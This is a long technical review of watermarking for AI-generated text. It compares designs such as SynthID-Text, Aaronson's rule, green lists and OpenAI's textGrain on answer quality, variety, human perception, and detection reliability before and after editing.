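Rieff and colleagues tested six models without a separate reasoning stage on 2,000 four-option medical questions. Their average accuracy was 79.0 percent without a watermark, 79.2 percent with two-candidate SynthID-Text, 78.8 percent with Aaronson's rule, and 77.7 percent with DipMark, a distortion-free relative of the green list. With this many questions, a real loss of about one point in the averages could still go undetected.

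Most of DipMark's loss came from Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 72.8 to 67.2 percent. Another table in the same paper shows a drop of only 1.6 points for this model, so the larger figure is uncertain. Explanations also got slightly worse. When Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, used DipMark, the share of answers that were correct but contained a reasoning flaw rose by 3.6 points. Rieff and colleagues attribute such effects to using a single fixed key.

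The repetition problem is clearer in long reasoning. Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, then discarded those that never finished, repeated themselves or reached a wrong answer. Without a watermark, 48.0 percent of the solutions remained. The share was 48.2 percent with SynthID-Text and 47.0 percent with the two-key design, but only 39.8 percent with Aaronson's original rule. These runs did not mask repeated contexts, and omitting that step can greatly reduce the number of usable solutions.

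The marked model may also reason at greater length. On 6,000 everyday questions in five languages, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B averaged 240 reasoning tokens with the two-key watermark and 207 without it. Sander and colleagues think this was probably chance, but the number rose in all five languages, which makes that explanation less convincing. Longer reasoning would take more time and money even if the answers were equally good. On Qwen 3.5-27B, the marking step itself added only 0.1 percent to the time per token with the two-key design and 0.4 percent with SynthID-Text.

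The marked model refused 0.7 percent of the same 6,000 questions and the unmarked model refused 0.6 percent, a difference well within chance. But these were ordinary questions, so the test can't show whether a watermark changes how a model responds to dangerous requests. The evidence on truthfulness is also indirect. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, Qwen scored 0.2 points higher with the watermark at the lower temperature and 1.8 points lower at the higher one.

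### Watermarks that shift the odds

Much of watermarking's reputation for harming quality comes from tests of green lists and similar methods in 2023 and 2024. Those tests found little damage as measured by perplexity, but larger losses in short answers, reasoning and following instructions. More recent experiments confirm the harm and show that it varies greatly between tasks and models.

*WaterSearch* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared several such watermarks on ten tasks, with each set to a detection rate of about 95 percent. It then added a search step, in which the software writes five drafts of each passage, one of them unmarked, and keeps the one that best combines a strong mark with closeness to the unmarked draft. With Qwen2.5-7B and an ordinary green list, the search step raised the score on HotpotQA, a test with short factual answers, from 36.1 to 45.9. A code-completion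 score rose from 15.2 to 20.2, and one for open-ended instructions from 6.4 to 11.1. The score for summaries of news articles rose only from 12.2 to 13.5, and one short-answer task showed no gain.

The search step pulls the text back towards what the unmarked model would have written, so these gains suggest how much the plain green list was lowering scores. Short answers gained most, as expected, since a single unsuitable word can spoil one, whereas a summary has many acceptable wordings and is scored as a whole.

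Explanations can also get worse even when accuracy falls only slightly. Rieff and colleagues raised the strength of each watermark until they could detect at least 99 percent of answers. For SynthID-Text on Phi-4, this meant using five candidates per tournament round instead of two, which shifts the model's word probabilities. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, but the share of answers that were correct but contained a flaw rose from 11.4 to 26.3 percent. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model that also reads images, lost 2.1 points of accuracy and invented 39 more medical terms per 100 questions. Across the tests, watermarked answers included "pentaprazole" for the stomach drug pantoprazole and "plutonium channels" for potassium channels.

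For models that reason before they answer, a watermark's effect on accuracy depends on where the software places it. Rieff and colleagues tested four such models with green lists, marking either the whole output or only the final answer. The best, Qwen-3.5-27B, answered 94.6 percent of questions correctly without a watermark. With a very strong bonus of 5, which multiplies the weight of every green token by about 148, marking the whole output cut its accuracy to 77.1 percent and made its output 36 percent longer. Marking only the answer gave an accuracy of 94.1 percent and a detection rate of 98.8 percent.

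The marked reasoning tended to repeat itself. In one example, the model kept returning to a calcium level it had already found to be normal. At a bonus of 3, marking everything lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 0.6 points, though its output was still 13 percent longer. Users normally see only the final answer, so marking the hidden reasoning does little to help identify public text.

*Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* also found that many existing watermarks noticeably lowered accuracy in mathematics. The paper introduces a watermark designed for reasoning models. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 71.34 percent with this watermark on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 71.52 percent without a watermark.

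### Quality against detection rate

A company that uses one of these designs has to choose a watermark strength. Rieff and colleagues measured the result at each setting, and the table gives their figures for the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They stopped raising the strength once the detection rate reached 99 percent, so two rows are incomplete.

| Setting | 8B: detection rate | 8B: accuracy | 70B: detection rate | 70B: accuracy |
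|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 72.8% | – | 91.0% |
| SynthID-Text, 2 candidates | 85.9% | 71.7% | 38.3% | 89.8% |
| SynthID-Text, 3 candidates | 98.3% | 65.0% | 63.9% | 89.6% |
| SynthID-Text, 4 candidates | 100% | 48.4% | 79.4% | 89.6% |
| Green list, bonus of 0.5 | 18.6% | 70.5% | 6.4% | 90.1% |
| Green list, bonus of 1 | 63.0% | 69.6% | 22.2% | 90.0% |
| Green list, bonus of 2 | 99.2% | 64.5% | 70.7% | 89.6% |
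| Green list, bonus of 3 | – | – | 95.2% | 90.0% |
| Green list, bonus of 4 | – | – | 99.1% | 90.4% |

SynthID-Text is distortion-free with two candidates. A third candidate introduces distortion because it gives tokens with a high keyed number another chance to enter and win each round, so more of them reach the text. For the small model, this raised the detection rate by 12 points and lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points. A fourth candidate lowered accuracy by almost 17 points but raised the detection rate by less than 2, because nearly every answer was already detectable with three.

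A green list allows finer control than SynthID-Text because its bonus can take any value, while SynthID-Text's number of candidates has to be a whole number. Without a watermark, about 12 percent of Phi-4's answers contained a confident error. This share rose gradually as the green list's bonus increased. With SynthID-Text, it stayed near 14 percent up to a detection rate of 84 percent, then jumped to 19 percent at a detection rate of 97 percent and to 25 percent at 99 percent.

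The large Llama model's accuracy, by contrast, barely changed at any setting, but each setting produced a much weaker mark than in the small model. Larger models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next tokens, which leaves less entropy for the watermark to use. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) saw the same effect in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, when they had models reword existing texts and add a watermark. Larger models preserved the meaning better but carried weaker marks than smaller ones. Code was hard to mark with models of any size, because a reworded program still has to work.

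But size does not fully explain the difference. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model as large as the bigger Llama, fell from 73.8 to 54.9 percent correct with a green-list bonus of 5, at a detection rate of 98.8 percent. UltraMedical-70B fell from 86.6 to 63.1 percent under the strongest SynthID-Text setting. Rieff and colleagues did not establish why the specialised models lost so much accuracy.

A company can also strengthen SynthID-Text without shifting the average odds by adding two-candidate rounds, but this reduces variety. Aaronson's original rule has no strength setting, so its detection rate depends on how much free choice the model has. Raising the temperature adds free choice, but it changes the writing even without a watermark.

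### Variety at a fixed detection rate

A fair comparison of designs has to hold the detection rate constant, because the number of candidates and the size of the bonus are not comparable settings. In an experiment on variety, Gloaguen and colleagues adjusted several designs until each reached a detection rate of 95 percent, then used Llama-3.1-8B to write 100 answers to each of 100 everyday questions. They measured quality by perplexity and variety by self-BLEU.

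As the mathematics predicts, the designs that produced the most natural text, measured by perplexity, had the least variety. These were Aaronson's rule and a new design that limits only average perplexity, and each gave identical or nearly identical answers when asked the same question again. Designs that limit the change under every key, such as the green list, kept more variety but had higher perplexity.

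Gloaguen and colleagues also measured the same model's accuracy on short programs and school mathematics. At equal detection rates, their average-perplexity design did best, followed by Aaronson's rule and then SynthID-Text. Rieff and colleagues later tested a version of the average-perplexity design on medical questions and found that it was prone to spelling errors, which the earlier tests had not revealed. At a detection rate of 99 percent, Phi-4 misspelled about 70 more medical terms per 100 questions than it did without a watermark.

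*TextSeal*'s two-key design loses less variety than Aaronson's original rule because it uses the second key for about a tenth of tokens. In tests by Sander and colleagues, the design produced more varied output than SynthID-Text at the same strength of evidence.

### Agents and deployed models

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as calling software tools, and one bad choice can ruin the actions that follow. The few tests on agents mostly cover watermarks placed in the agent's choice of actions rather than its choice of words. *TRACE* (2026) compared two such watermarks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent with the distortion-free watermark performed as well as the unmarked agent, within normal variation. The biased watermark lowered the success rate by 8.1 points on familiar kinds of task and by 3.2 points on unfamiliar ones. Most of the damage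 occurred where few actions made sense.

*LoRo-Mark* (2026) also found that two existing agent watermarks lowered performance, by differing amounts, on data, business and social media tasks. Its own method avoids this loss by responding only to special test requests. That may help an owner prove that someone has copied an agent, but it does not mark the text that the agent normally writes.

*WorldMark* (2026) notes that ordinary text watermarks are largely untested in agents. Nearly all the benchmarks above give the model one question and score one response. In an agent, each watermarked output becomes part of the input for the next step, so small errors could accumulate, or the agent could notice and correct them.

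These tests also use models that anyone can download, most of them far smaller than the systems companies sell. Outsiders can rarely add a watermark to a closed model or get an unmarked version of a watermarked one. The results for the large Llama model suggest that the most capable systems may lose little accuracy even under a biased watermark, but also that a distortion-free watermark may be hard to detect in their text. With two-candidate SynthID-Text, the detector missed more than 60 percent of that model's answers, which were typically a few hundred words long. A company that wanted to catch more texts of that length might be tempted to use a stronger setting.

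## What readers and users notice

Benchmarks can count wrong answers and repeated phrases, but finding out whether a paragraph reads worse requires asking people. Google compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers in its own chatbot, and a blogger tested whether readers could pick out a watermarked answer. Neither found good evidence that people notice the watermark, but both tests could have missed a small loss of style.

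### The live test in Gemini

Google sent part of Gemini's traffic to a model with SynthID-Text switched on and compared its ratings with those of the unmarked model. Users typed their ordinary requests and could give any answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, but couldn't see which model had answered. The comparison covered about 20 million responses. According to Google's 2024 paper in *Nature*, as quoted by Daring Fireball, the marked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02 percent lower. Both differences were well within the range of chance. Google called the difference in quality negligible and put the distortion-free mode into regular service.

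The test was less precise than the figure of 20 million suggests, because Google calculated both rates as shares of the feedback it received, and the quoted passage doesn't give the number of ratings. (If both rates are shares of the same total, the two gaps should be equal, so rounding or a different definition must explain the mismatch.) Suppose half the responses were marked and users rated one in 100. Each model would then have 100,000 ratings, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.4 percentage points, so the test could miss a watermark that turned one rating in 250 from a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down. If users rated only one response in 1,000, it could miss a change in one rating in 70.

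### Gruber's objection to thumbs ratings

Gruber considers the ratings worthless as evidence about quality because he doubts that a click can measure word choice at all. He wouldn't press thumbs-down if a chatbot wrote that its favourite fruits were "mango and bananas" when "mango and pineapple" would have been better. He would for "mango and airplanes", but nobody expects a watermark to produce that.

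He is right about a single word. But a watermark can influence many word choices in a long answer, and Gruber's complaint is that it makes those choices worse on the whole. If so, the answer would contain a dozen slightly weaker words. Among millions of users, some are undecided about giving an answer a thumbs-up, and a few of them would decide against it if the answer were slightly weaker. With enough ratings, the average would fall, even if hardly anyone could say why.

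How well the test detects worse prose depends on what people are rating. Somebody who asked for a spreadsheet formula probably rates whether it works. Suppose only one rating in 20 depends on the prose, and a watermark turns one in 20 of those from positive to negative. The overall rate would shift by 0.25 percentage points, which is less than the 0.4 points that chance could produce with 100,000 ratings per model. So the test could miss a loss of quality that changed 5 percent of the ratings that depend on prose. It is much better evidence that watermarking doesn't cause wrong or garbled answers, because more people would mark those down.

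Gruber also takes "negligible" to mean that the text is slightly worse and that readers are too careless to notice. The ratings don't support that, because the small differences favored the watermarked text. He suggests that watermarking may be one reason why Gemini writes less well than its rivals, but Gemini did no better in the test without the watermark. His other suggestion, that Gemini's prose may have been too mediocre for anyone to notice further damage, is more plausible. The 2024 result for Gemini may therefore not hold for a model whose users expect better writing.

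### Side-by-side comparisons

Raters are more likely to notice a small difference between two answers when they compare them side by side. According to Anthropic, Google's paper also describes a controlled side-by-side study in which human raters saw no difference in quality between watermarked and unwatermarked answers. Anthropic's one-sentence summary leaves out how many raters and answers there were and what Google asked the raters.

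Small preferences are hard to detect without many comparisons. If raters have to choose one answer from each pair, chance could produce a 60–40 percent split among 100 pairs, or about 53–47 percent among 1,000. A study of 1,000 pairs could therefore fail to detect a watermark that made readers prefer the unmarked answer 52 percent of the time. Meta's test of its two-key watermark was larger, with 6,000 comparisons in five languages, and also found no perceptible difference in quality. If each comparison was an independent choice, that is enough to detect a preference of about 51.3 percent.

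Even a large comparison of this kind measures style only crudely, because raters will usually choose between two answers based on chance differences, such as a better example or a more abrupt ending.

### Goedecke's quiz

*Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, by the blogger Sean Goedecke, describes a 2026 quiz that tested whether readers could tell which answer was watermarked. Goedecke had already argued publicly that watermarks don't make text worse. For each of ten questions, he used the open model Qwen3-30B to write three answers, one of them watermarked with SynthID-Text. Readers who guessed every time would score 3.33 out of 10 on average.

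The first 278 people averaged 3.92 out of 10, which suggested they could sometimes identify the marked answer. But 51 of them scored exactly 6, when guessing would produce about 16 such scores. The marked answer was the first option in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always clicked the first option got 6. Goedecke reshuffled the answers, and the next 73 people averaged 3.4.

Goedecke concluded that people were guessing. But with 73 participants, the average score has a margin of error of about 0.34, so the true average could be as high as 3.7. Readers would average 3.7 if they recognised the watermark in 6 percent of the questions and guessed the rest.

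The quiz later reached about 4,700 responses, with an average of 3.44. With so many people, pure guessing would rarely produce an average above 3.38, so it probably doesn't explain the result. Goedecke attributes this to participants who still clicked the first option every time, which gave them a score of 4 after the reshuffle. His explanation fits the numbers. To produce an average of 3.44, about 16 percent of participants would have to have done this, and the surplus of sixes in the first round suggests that about 13 percent did. At 13 percent the expected average is 3.42, and chance could account for the rest. Even if the whole excess over guessing were due to skill, readers would be recognising the watermark in fewer than 2 percent of the questions.

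The small number of watermarked texts is a more serious weakness than the number of people, because all 4,700 responses concern the same ten texts. If a quarter of all watermarked texts had an obvious flaw, a set of ten would still contain no flawed ones about one time in 18. Goedecke also counted only total scores, so 44 percent of people could have gotten one particular question right without it being visible in the average of 3.44.

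The quiz also asked people to find the watermark, not to choose the best answer. A reader who found one answer a little flat might not connect that to the watermark, and would then guess like everybody else. An older study shows that a watermark can be hard to notice and still reduce quality. *PostMark* (2024) introduced a watermark that inserts selected words into a finished text, a method quite different from the one used in Claude. Human readers couldn't reliably spot the inserted words, but every relatively robust watermark the study tested made text less factually accurate. Readers are unlikely to notice a wrong fact in a fluent sentence unless they already know the right one.

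### What the companies report about their own tests

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, the Chinese science journalist Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026) describes the method as distortion-free, with a limit on how much of the model's entropy any one key may use up.

Fan reports that OpenAI ran its frontier model Astra with the watermark on several established benchmarks and found no practically meaningful decline, but gives no scores. There could have been a small decline that OpenAI considered unimportant, and benchmarks of this kind mostly don't test prose. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI also said textGrain matched or exceeded the other watermarks it tried, again without figures. That comparison would not reveal a quality loss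 that all the watermarks share.

Anthropic reports that in its internal tests, watermarking had no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. It gives no numbers and doesn't explain how it measured creativity. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* goes further, stating that the watermark doesn't change the meaning, quality or readability of a response.

A test that finds no difference in quality supports the claim that there is none only if it was precise enough to rule out any loss that matters, or if there is some other reason to expect none. A test with ten readers would very probably find no difference even if there were a fairly large one. For distortion-free watermarks there is another reason to expect no loss, because they provably leave the average odds of each word unchanged. A null result for one of them is mainly a check that the software works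 as designed and that the particular key isn't doing harm. The same result for a green list would be less reassuring, since some change is expected in theory and the test may have been too small to detect it.

The French company Mistral published a more detailed account, *Keyrings and TextOrca*, on 2 December 2026. The paper describes a watermark based on Aaronson's rule and reports no significant difference on benchmarks of quality or of agent tasks, which earlier research had barely covered. Mistral measures the loss of variety between answers separately, compares competing designs at the same loss, and doesn't treat the benchmark results as proof that the watermark has no drawbacks.

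### Asking for another answer

Keyvan (2026), a blogger, argues in *AI text watermarking and quality loss* that the human tests missed a loss of variety between answers because raters judged one answer at a time. Google acknowledges in the supplement to its paper that marked answers to the same prompt resemble each other more than unmarked ones do, and that this could lower the quality of a system that generates many answers and picks the best. Keyvan points out that users do much the same by hand. Someone who dislikes a suggested ending for a sentence presses retry, and may get an ending very close to the one they rejected.

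Some people also ask a chatbot the same question several times and trust the answer more if it stays the same. If the watermark uses a fixed key, the repeated answers are less independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the model is right.

For a single answer, a watermark can simply replace one set of random numbers with another. That doesn't help a user who presses retry, so Keyvan is right in practice to conclude that a watermark must involve more than this swap.

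There is little evidence about how noticeable the effect is. Keyvan cites Natzir Turrado, a consultant who set up SynthID-Text on an open model and asked it five times, in the same words, for an account of a memorable seaside visit. Four of the five answers began almost identically, with the narrator's heart singing or dancing at the memory. Without the watermark, three of the answers opened in different ways. Five answers to one prompt can't show how often this happens, and the repetition also depends heavily on how the company manages its keys. Mistral's design picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request, which restores much of the variety.

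Thumbs ratings are a poor way to detect this kind of loss, because a user who presses retry three times and then gives up may never rate anything.

### A better test of prose

A more convincing test would first set the smallest loss in quality that matters, because that determines how many pairs of answers it needs. Researchers would need at least 2,400 pairs to rule out a 52 to 48 preference for unmarked text, and nearly 10,000 to rule out 51 to 49. Each pair should come from a different prompt, or the test would repeat the main weakness of Goedecke's quiz. The prompts should ask for letters, speeches and stories, where wording matters most, and the readers should include professional editors. Some pairs should consist of two unmarked answers, to reveal readers' habits, such as favouring the first answer.

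Editors could test Gruber's complaint about individual words much more directly than a thumbs-down does by crossing out every word they would replace, without knowing which texts were watermarked. If they crossed out 20 words in every 1,000 of unmarked text, and each crossing-out was independent of the others, 150,000 words each of marked and unmarked text would give a margin of error of about one word per 1,000 for the difference between them. In practice, some editors would cross out far more words than others, so the test would need more text.

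Researchers need to test variety separately. They could let people press retry until they were satisfied and count the attempts with and without the watermark. They would have to repeat this with several watermark keys, since any one key might produce unusually good or bad wording.

Generating the texts would be cheap. Goedecke paid about two dollars to rent the hardware for his quiz, so most of the expense would be the readers' time. Outsiders can now also run such a test on some of OpenAI's commercial models. Rijo reports that business customers and developers who use these models through OpenAI's programming interface get unmarked text unless they switch the watermark on, so they can generate both kinds from the same model. Nemecek and colleagues note that users cannot turn off Claude's watermark, so only Anthropic can make the same comparison for Claude.

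## How reliably marked text can be recognised

Readers barely notice a watermark, if at all, so its usefulness depends on the detector. Detectors do well on a few hundred words of ordinary prose copied straight from the model, but badly on short texts, texts that gave the model little choice of words, and texts that someone has reworded. The arithmetic of Aaronson's method explains all three weaknesses, and the rates OpenAI measured in 2026 roughly agree with it.

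### How the detector scores a text

Aaronson's rule gives every token a keyed random number r between 0 and 1 and favours tokens with high numbers. To test a text, the detector recomputes r for each token on the page and gives the token a score of

−ln(1 − r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A number of 0.5 scores 0.69, 0.9 scores 2.30 and 0.99 scores 4.61, so a few numbers very close to 1 raise the total a lot. The detector then adds up the scores.

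A reader of Aaronson's blog asked how a detector could work without the user's prompt, since the odds of each word depend on the prompt and can't be reconstructed from the text alone. Aaronson replied that this was the main technical problem his method solved. The detector doesn't need the odds, because the keyed numbers depend only on the key and the preceding few words. If somebody copies only the third paragraph of an answer, the detector loses just the scores of that paragraph's first few words.

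In unmarked text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of −ln(1 − r) is 1. This holds for any writer and any style, because nobody without the key can favour tokens with high numbers.

In marked text, the average depends on how much choice the model had. The proof of Aaronson's rule showed that the winning token's r^(1/p) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that its r is below x is therefore x^(1/p), which is also the chance that 1/p separate random numbers are all below x. So the winner's number behaves like the highest of 1/p ordinary random numbers. "Grey", with a probability of 20 percent, in effect gets the highest of five, and the average score of the highest of five is

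1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28

Sums of this kind are called harmonic numbers. For "overcast", 1/p is 1.25, and the standard extension of harmonic numbers to fractions gives 1.15. The software picks "overcast" 80 percent of the time, so the average score at this choice is

0.8 × 1.15 + 0.2 × 2.28 = 1.38

If only one token is possible, p is 1 and there is only one random number to choose from, so the average stays at 1, the same as in unmarked text. Aaronson made this point to a commenter who joked that a watermark would turn "2+2=4" into "2+2=5". There is almost no entropy after "2+2=", so the watermark does nothing there.

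SynthID-Text needs a different score because its keyed numbers are 0 or 1, but the principle is the same. In unmarked text, half the tokens have a 1. One two-candidate round at the 80/20 choice raises that to 58 percent. Each further round adds evidence, but less than the one before, because earlier rounds have already narrowed the choice between tokens.

### How much text the detector needs

Aaronson's detector adds up a score for each token. Unmarked texts of n tokens average a total of n, and chance typically shifts the total by about √n. At 100 tokens, only one unmarked text in 100 exceeds a total of about 125. If every token were a choice between two options with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, marked texts of that length would average 138, and about 87 percent of them would exceed 125. At the same false-positive rate, the detector would catch only about half of marked texts with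 50 tokens and about 99 percent of those with 200.

The table gives the text length at which a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would catch roughly half of marked texts, if every token offered the same choice between two words. Real text instead mixes free word choices with nearly forced ones.

| Odds at each token | Entropy per token | Average score when marked | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
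| 50/50 | 1.00 bits | 1.50 | 27 |
| 80/20 | 0.72 bits | 1.38 | 46 |
| 95/5 | 0.29 bits | 1.16 | 225 |
| 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 1.05 | about 2,400 |
| Forced | 0 bits | 1.00 | No length is enough |

The required length rises so steeply because the signal grows in proportion to n, while the noise grows only as √n. If each token adds an average excess of d over the unmarked score of 1, the total excess is d × n. For a false-positive rate of 1 percent, this total must exceed about 2.33 × √n, so n must be about (2.33/d)², plus a small correction for short texts. The excess is roughly proportional to entropy, and each bit adds between 0.45 and 0.69 to the average score, depending on how the odds are spread. Halving the entropy per token therefore roughly quadruples the required length.

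A list of dates and place names has few free choices, so even a long one may carry too little signal. Aaronson expects most code, by contrast, to have plenty of entropy, because programmers can vary the names of variables, the spacing and the order of a sum (c=a+b or c=b+a). This is more true of a program written from scratch than of a small correction to an existing one, where the surrounding code already determines most of these choices.

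Light proofreading leaves almost no watermark signal. Suppose Claude returns a corrected letter of 300 tokens, of which only 15 involved a real choice, at odds of 80/20. Those 15 tokens add about 5.6 to the total of 300 expected from unmarked text, but the detector flags a letter only when the total is about 42 above that. It would flag around 2 percent of such letters, compared with 1 percent of letters that Claude had never seen.

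The detector for the undetectable watermark by Christ and colleagues similarly needs an unbroken stretch of model output with enough total entropy. They give theoretical and experimental reasons to expect this total to grow roughly in proportion to length.

A plain sum counts forced tokens even though they contribute only noise. If 25 of a text's 100 tokens are 80/20 choices and the rest are forced, the plain sum would catch about 7 percent of such texts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Counting only the 25 unforced tokens would raise that to about a quarter. In practice, a detector can only estimate which tokens to count, because it has neither the prompt nor the model's original probabilities. Sander and colleagues weight each token by its entropy. Mistral uses probabilities to weight tokens in a different way, and reports that its detector, TextOrca, caught more marked answers than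 theirs when both scored the same texts.

Repetition can distort a detector's score. A song lyric that repeats one line 30 times also repeats the same keyed numbers 30 times, and if those numbers happen to be high, a detector that counts every repetition would flag the lyric even if a person wrote it. Counting each repeated phrase only once prevents this.

### Measured detection rates

OpenAI's textGrain scores tokens with the same formula as Aaronson's method. Rijo reports textGrain's detection rates for psychology passages of two lengths. The table lists these rates alongside Mistral's figure for its own watermark and SynthID-Text's result from the earlier comparison of designs on a small Qwen model.

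| Watermark | Text | Tokens | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain | Psychology | 200 | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain | Psychology | 400 | 1% | about 95% |
| Mistral's Keyrings | Outputs of Mistral's ML4 model | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% |
| SynthID-Text | News-style passages from a small model | 200 | 1% | 98.6% |

By Rijo's rule of thumb, 200 tokens are about 150 words, a long paragraph. If the model had been equally free in its choice of words in all the psychology passages, the detection rate should have risen from 80 percent at 200 tokens to about 98 percent at 400. The measured rate at 400 was 95 percent, probably because the model had much less choice in some passages than in others. Passages that leave little choice stay hard to detect even when they are long.

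Subject matter can therefore affect detection more than length does. OpenAI reported "substantially lower" detection rates for text with less flexible wording, such as mathematics. Detection also depends on the model. In the medical tests, SynthID-Text was far harder to detect in answers from the large Llama model than in those from the small one. The 98.6 percent in the table comes from a small base model continuing news stories, which is close to the best case for a watermark.

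Language could also affect how reliably marked text is recognised. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper, told Fan that the method should in theory work in any language, but that settings tuned on English need recalibrating for Chinese.

Mistral's result looks stronger, because its detector allowed only a tenth as many false positives as OpenAI's. Mistral also compared its watermark with textGrain, SynthID-Text and Sander and colleagues' design, with each set to reduce the variety between answers by the same amount, and its own performed best on all three models it tried. OpenAI made a similar claim for textGrain two months before Mistral published its design, and both companies were judging their own products.

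In theory, textGrain should be harder to detect than Aaronson's method. Even with a fixed key, textGrain still chooses each word partly at random, whereas Aaronson's rule does not, so each word gives less evidence of the watermark. In Li's simplified example, the model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold", and a given key only moves the chance of "warm" to 70 or 30 percent.

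Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculated how unpredictable a text must be for any detector to find the watermark. They measure unpredictability by the chance that the model picks a token other than the most likely one. Ignoring constant factors, this chance must be above 1/√n in an unedited text of n tokens for the basic form of textGrain, but only above 1/n for Aaronson's method. For 400 tokens, the thresholds are 5 percent and 0.25 percent. The results apply to very long texts, so these figures show only the rough size of the difference.

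The difference matters mainly for text with little free choice, such as mathematics, and disappears where the model has plenty of choice. Aaronson's method also needs a more sophisticated detector to have the advantage, because a detector that just adds up the scores has the same 1/√n limit. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a small example of a watermark that leaves as much chance in the draw as textGrain does but is detectable where textGrain isn't. They conclude that the weakness comes from the way OpenAI built textGrain, so a company may be able to keep variety without giving up this much detection.

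### Detection after editing

The figures so far are for unedited text. OpenAI also tested 400-token passages after replacing some of the words with synonyms. According to Fan, the detection rate was 92 percent for the unedited passages, 66 percent with a tenth of the words replaced and 17 percent with a quarter replaced.

The detection rate falls faster than the share of changed words rises because each keyed number depends on the words before it, so changing one word alters its own number and those of the next few tokens. If each change spoils the scores of three tokens, a rough calculation gives a detection rate of 65 percent after a tenth of the words change and 23 percent after a quarter change, close to what OpenAI measured.

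Some of this damage is accidental. An editor who shortens a press release and replaces its clichés may change a quarter of the words without thinking about a watermark. The United Nations University (UNU) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging in its documentation that Claude's watermark may not survive heavy editing, paraphrase, translation or mixing with other writing. According to the same page, Anthropic also accepts that very short passages carry too little signal, and the code of practice for the EU rule exempts texts under 200 tokens.

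Longer texts can partly make up for editing. If editing leaves half the scores intact, the average excess per token halves, so the detector needs about four times as many tokens. An edited report of 5,000 words may still be recognisable when an edited email is not. Length doesn't help if an editor rewrites everything, because no keyed pattern remains.

Li thinks textGrain is useful mainly for detecting AI text that people copy and paste unchanged, and much less useful for detecting text that has been carefully reworded. OpenAI itself calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

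### When marked texts are rare

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how many of the checked texts carry the mark, so a false-positive rate of 1 percent does not mean that 99 percent of flags are correct. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If 10 of 1,000 checked texts are marked, it will flag about 8 of them and about 10 unmarked texts, so fewer than half of its flags will be correct. If 500 are marked, it will flag about 400 of them and about 5 unmarked texts, so about 99 percent of its flags will be correct.

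| Marked texts among 1,000 | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 1% | 160 | 8 | 95% |
| 200, with a quarter of the words changed | 17% | 1% | 34 | 8 | 81% |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 8 | about 10 | 45% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.1% | about 9 | about 1 | 90% |

If a detector flags 80 percent of marked texts and 1 percent of unmarked ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is marked by 80. When 200 of 1,000 texts are marked, a flag raises those odds from 1:4 to 20:1, which is good evidence. When only 10 are marked, the same detector raises them from 1:99 to about 0.8:1, so more than half the flags are wrong.

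The last row uses the lower end of Mistral's results. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten raises the value of a flag far more than the extra 11 points of detection do. A newspaper that checks thousands of mostly human letters should therefore prefer a strict threshold, even if it misses many marked letters.

A detector that reports its score gives better evidence than one that gives only a yes-or-no answer. A marked 400-token text with an 80/20 choice at every token would score about 551 on average, and an unmarked text would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring that high. Such a score would be convincing even if only one text in 1,000 were marked, while a score barely above the threshold would be weak evidence. TextOrca reports a p-value, which is the chance that an unmarked text would score at least as high.

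In the first row, the detector leaves 832 texts unflagged, and 40 of them are marked. So an unflagged text has about a 5 percent chance of carrying the mark, and it may also come from a model that has no watermark.

### Limits that no design can remove

Better detectors can't completely solve the problem of rewriting. Aaronson points to an impossibility result by the computer scientist Boaz Barak and colleagues, which suggests that no text watermark can be foolproof if certain plausible assumptions hold. The result is about "strong" watermarks, which nobody lacking the key can remove without making the text worse.

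Barak and colleagues assume that whoever changes the text can judge whether each version still answers the prompt well. They also assume that small changes often preserve quality, and that a chain of such changes can lead from any good answer to practically any other. If so, the text can end up as more or less any good answer, and which one no longer depends on the key.

Both assumptions are more plausible for a short essay on a familiar subject than for a long technical argument, where few people can judge quality and one altered step may ruin the rest. They also become more plausible as freely available models get better at judging and rewriting text. But the result shows only that removal is possible in principle, not that it is easy or that most people would bother. Someone with access to an equally good unmarked model would not need to remove a watermark.

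*Catch-22* (2026) describes a different limit, a conflict between surviving edits and staying hidden from people without the key. It treats the statistical difference between marked and unmarked text as an information budget, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities leave no statistical drift for outsiders to detect, while those that shift the probabilities of single tokens or whole sentences give outsiders more evidence with every sentence.

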